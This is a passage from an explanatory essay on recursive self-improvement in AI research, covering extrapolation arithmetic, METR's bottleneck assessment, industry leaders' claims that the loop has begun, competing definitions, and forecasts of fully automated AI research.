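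In her subtitle, Cotra raises the possibility that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple version of the calculation starts from Anthropic's two years of progress in twelve months. If every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace, the next two years' worth takes six months, the two after that take three months, and the whole infinite series takes one more year. Yudkowsky's example of the chip engineers uses the same arithmetic, and both fail in the same way if improvements get harder to find.

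METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it wasn't confident in this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The estimate of 9% per point may be too low by now if the effect is still growing, or it may have been too high from the start, because it came from engineers' reports of their own productivity.

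The model behind that estimate also allows for an acceleration in only some abilities. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at running a business or a biology laboratory. The loop needs only the abilities that help AI research, so it could sustain itself while other abilities lagged. Such an AI would be much less powerful than the one Yudkowsky imagined, which could use its new intelligence to develop nanotechnology.

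Revenue from better models also pays for more chips and data, which creates a slower loop through the economy, much like the one Hall described. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main calculation, although they consider it obvious that it already operates within AI companies. The loop could push progress past the threshold even if AI's direct contribution to research didn't, but only as fast as companies can build data centres.

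### Claims that the loop has closed

Leaders of AI companies now describe recursive self-improvement (RSI) as already happening. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that it "is starting to happen across the industry". The blogger therandomarchivist's post *2027* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, told investors that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. In November, according to the same post, OpenAI rated its new Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement.

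Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, goes further and describes the world as in the early to middle stages of runaway acceleration. Ramez Naam, who writes about technology, had argued the opposite in September in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?". He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with claims of rapid self-improvement. METR's assessment is newer than his essay and covers unreleased models, but it concerns a different company and uses clearly defined tasks, so it doesn't refute him on open-ended research.

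Much of the disagreement comes from using "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Amodei and Brin are right if it only means that AI helps to build better AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 reserves the term for full automation, with no human intervention needed. By that definition it hasn't happened, since people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Full automation also differs from self-sustaining acceleration, which could happen in a laboratory that still employed people and could fail to happen in an automated one if ideas became harder to find.

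Forecasts now put full automation of AI research quite near. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A paper by 22 researchers, published on 28 September 2026, reported some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both dates were proposed before METR's assessment, which led some forecasters to expect faster progress. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

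It may also become harder to tell when AI reaches that point. METR found in the spring that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models were still improving rapidly at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. A test of whether an AI can do three months of research needs problems of that length, people to attempt them for comparison, and experts to judge the results. If models improve twice as fast, evaluators have half as long to prepare each new test.
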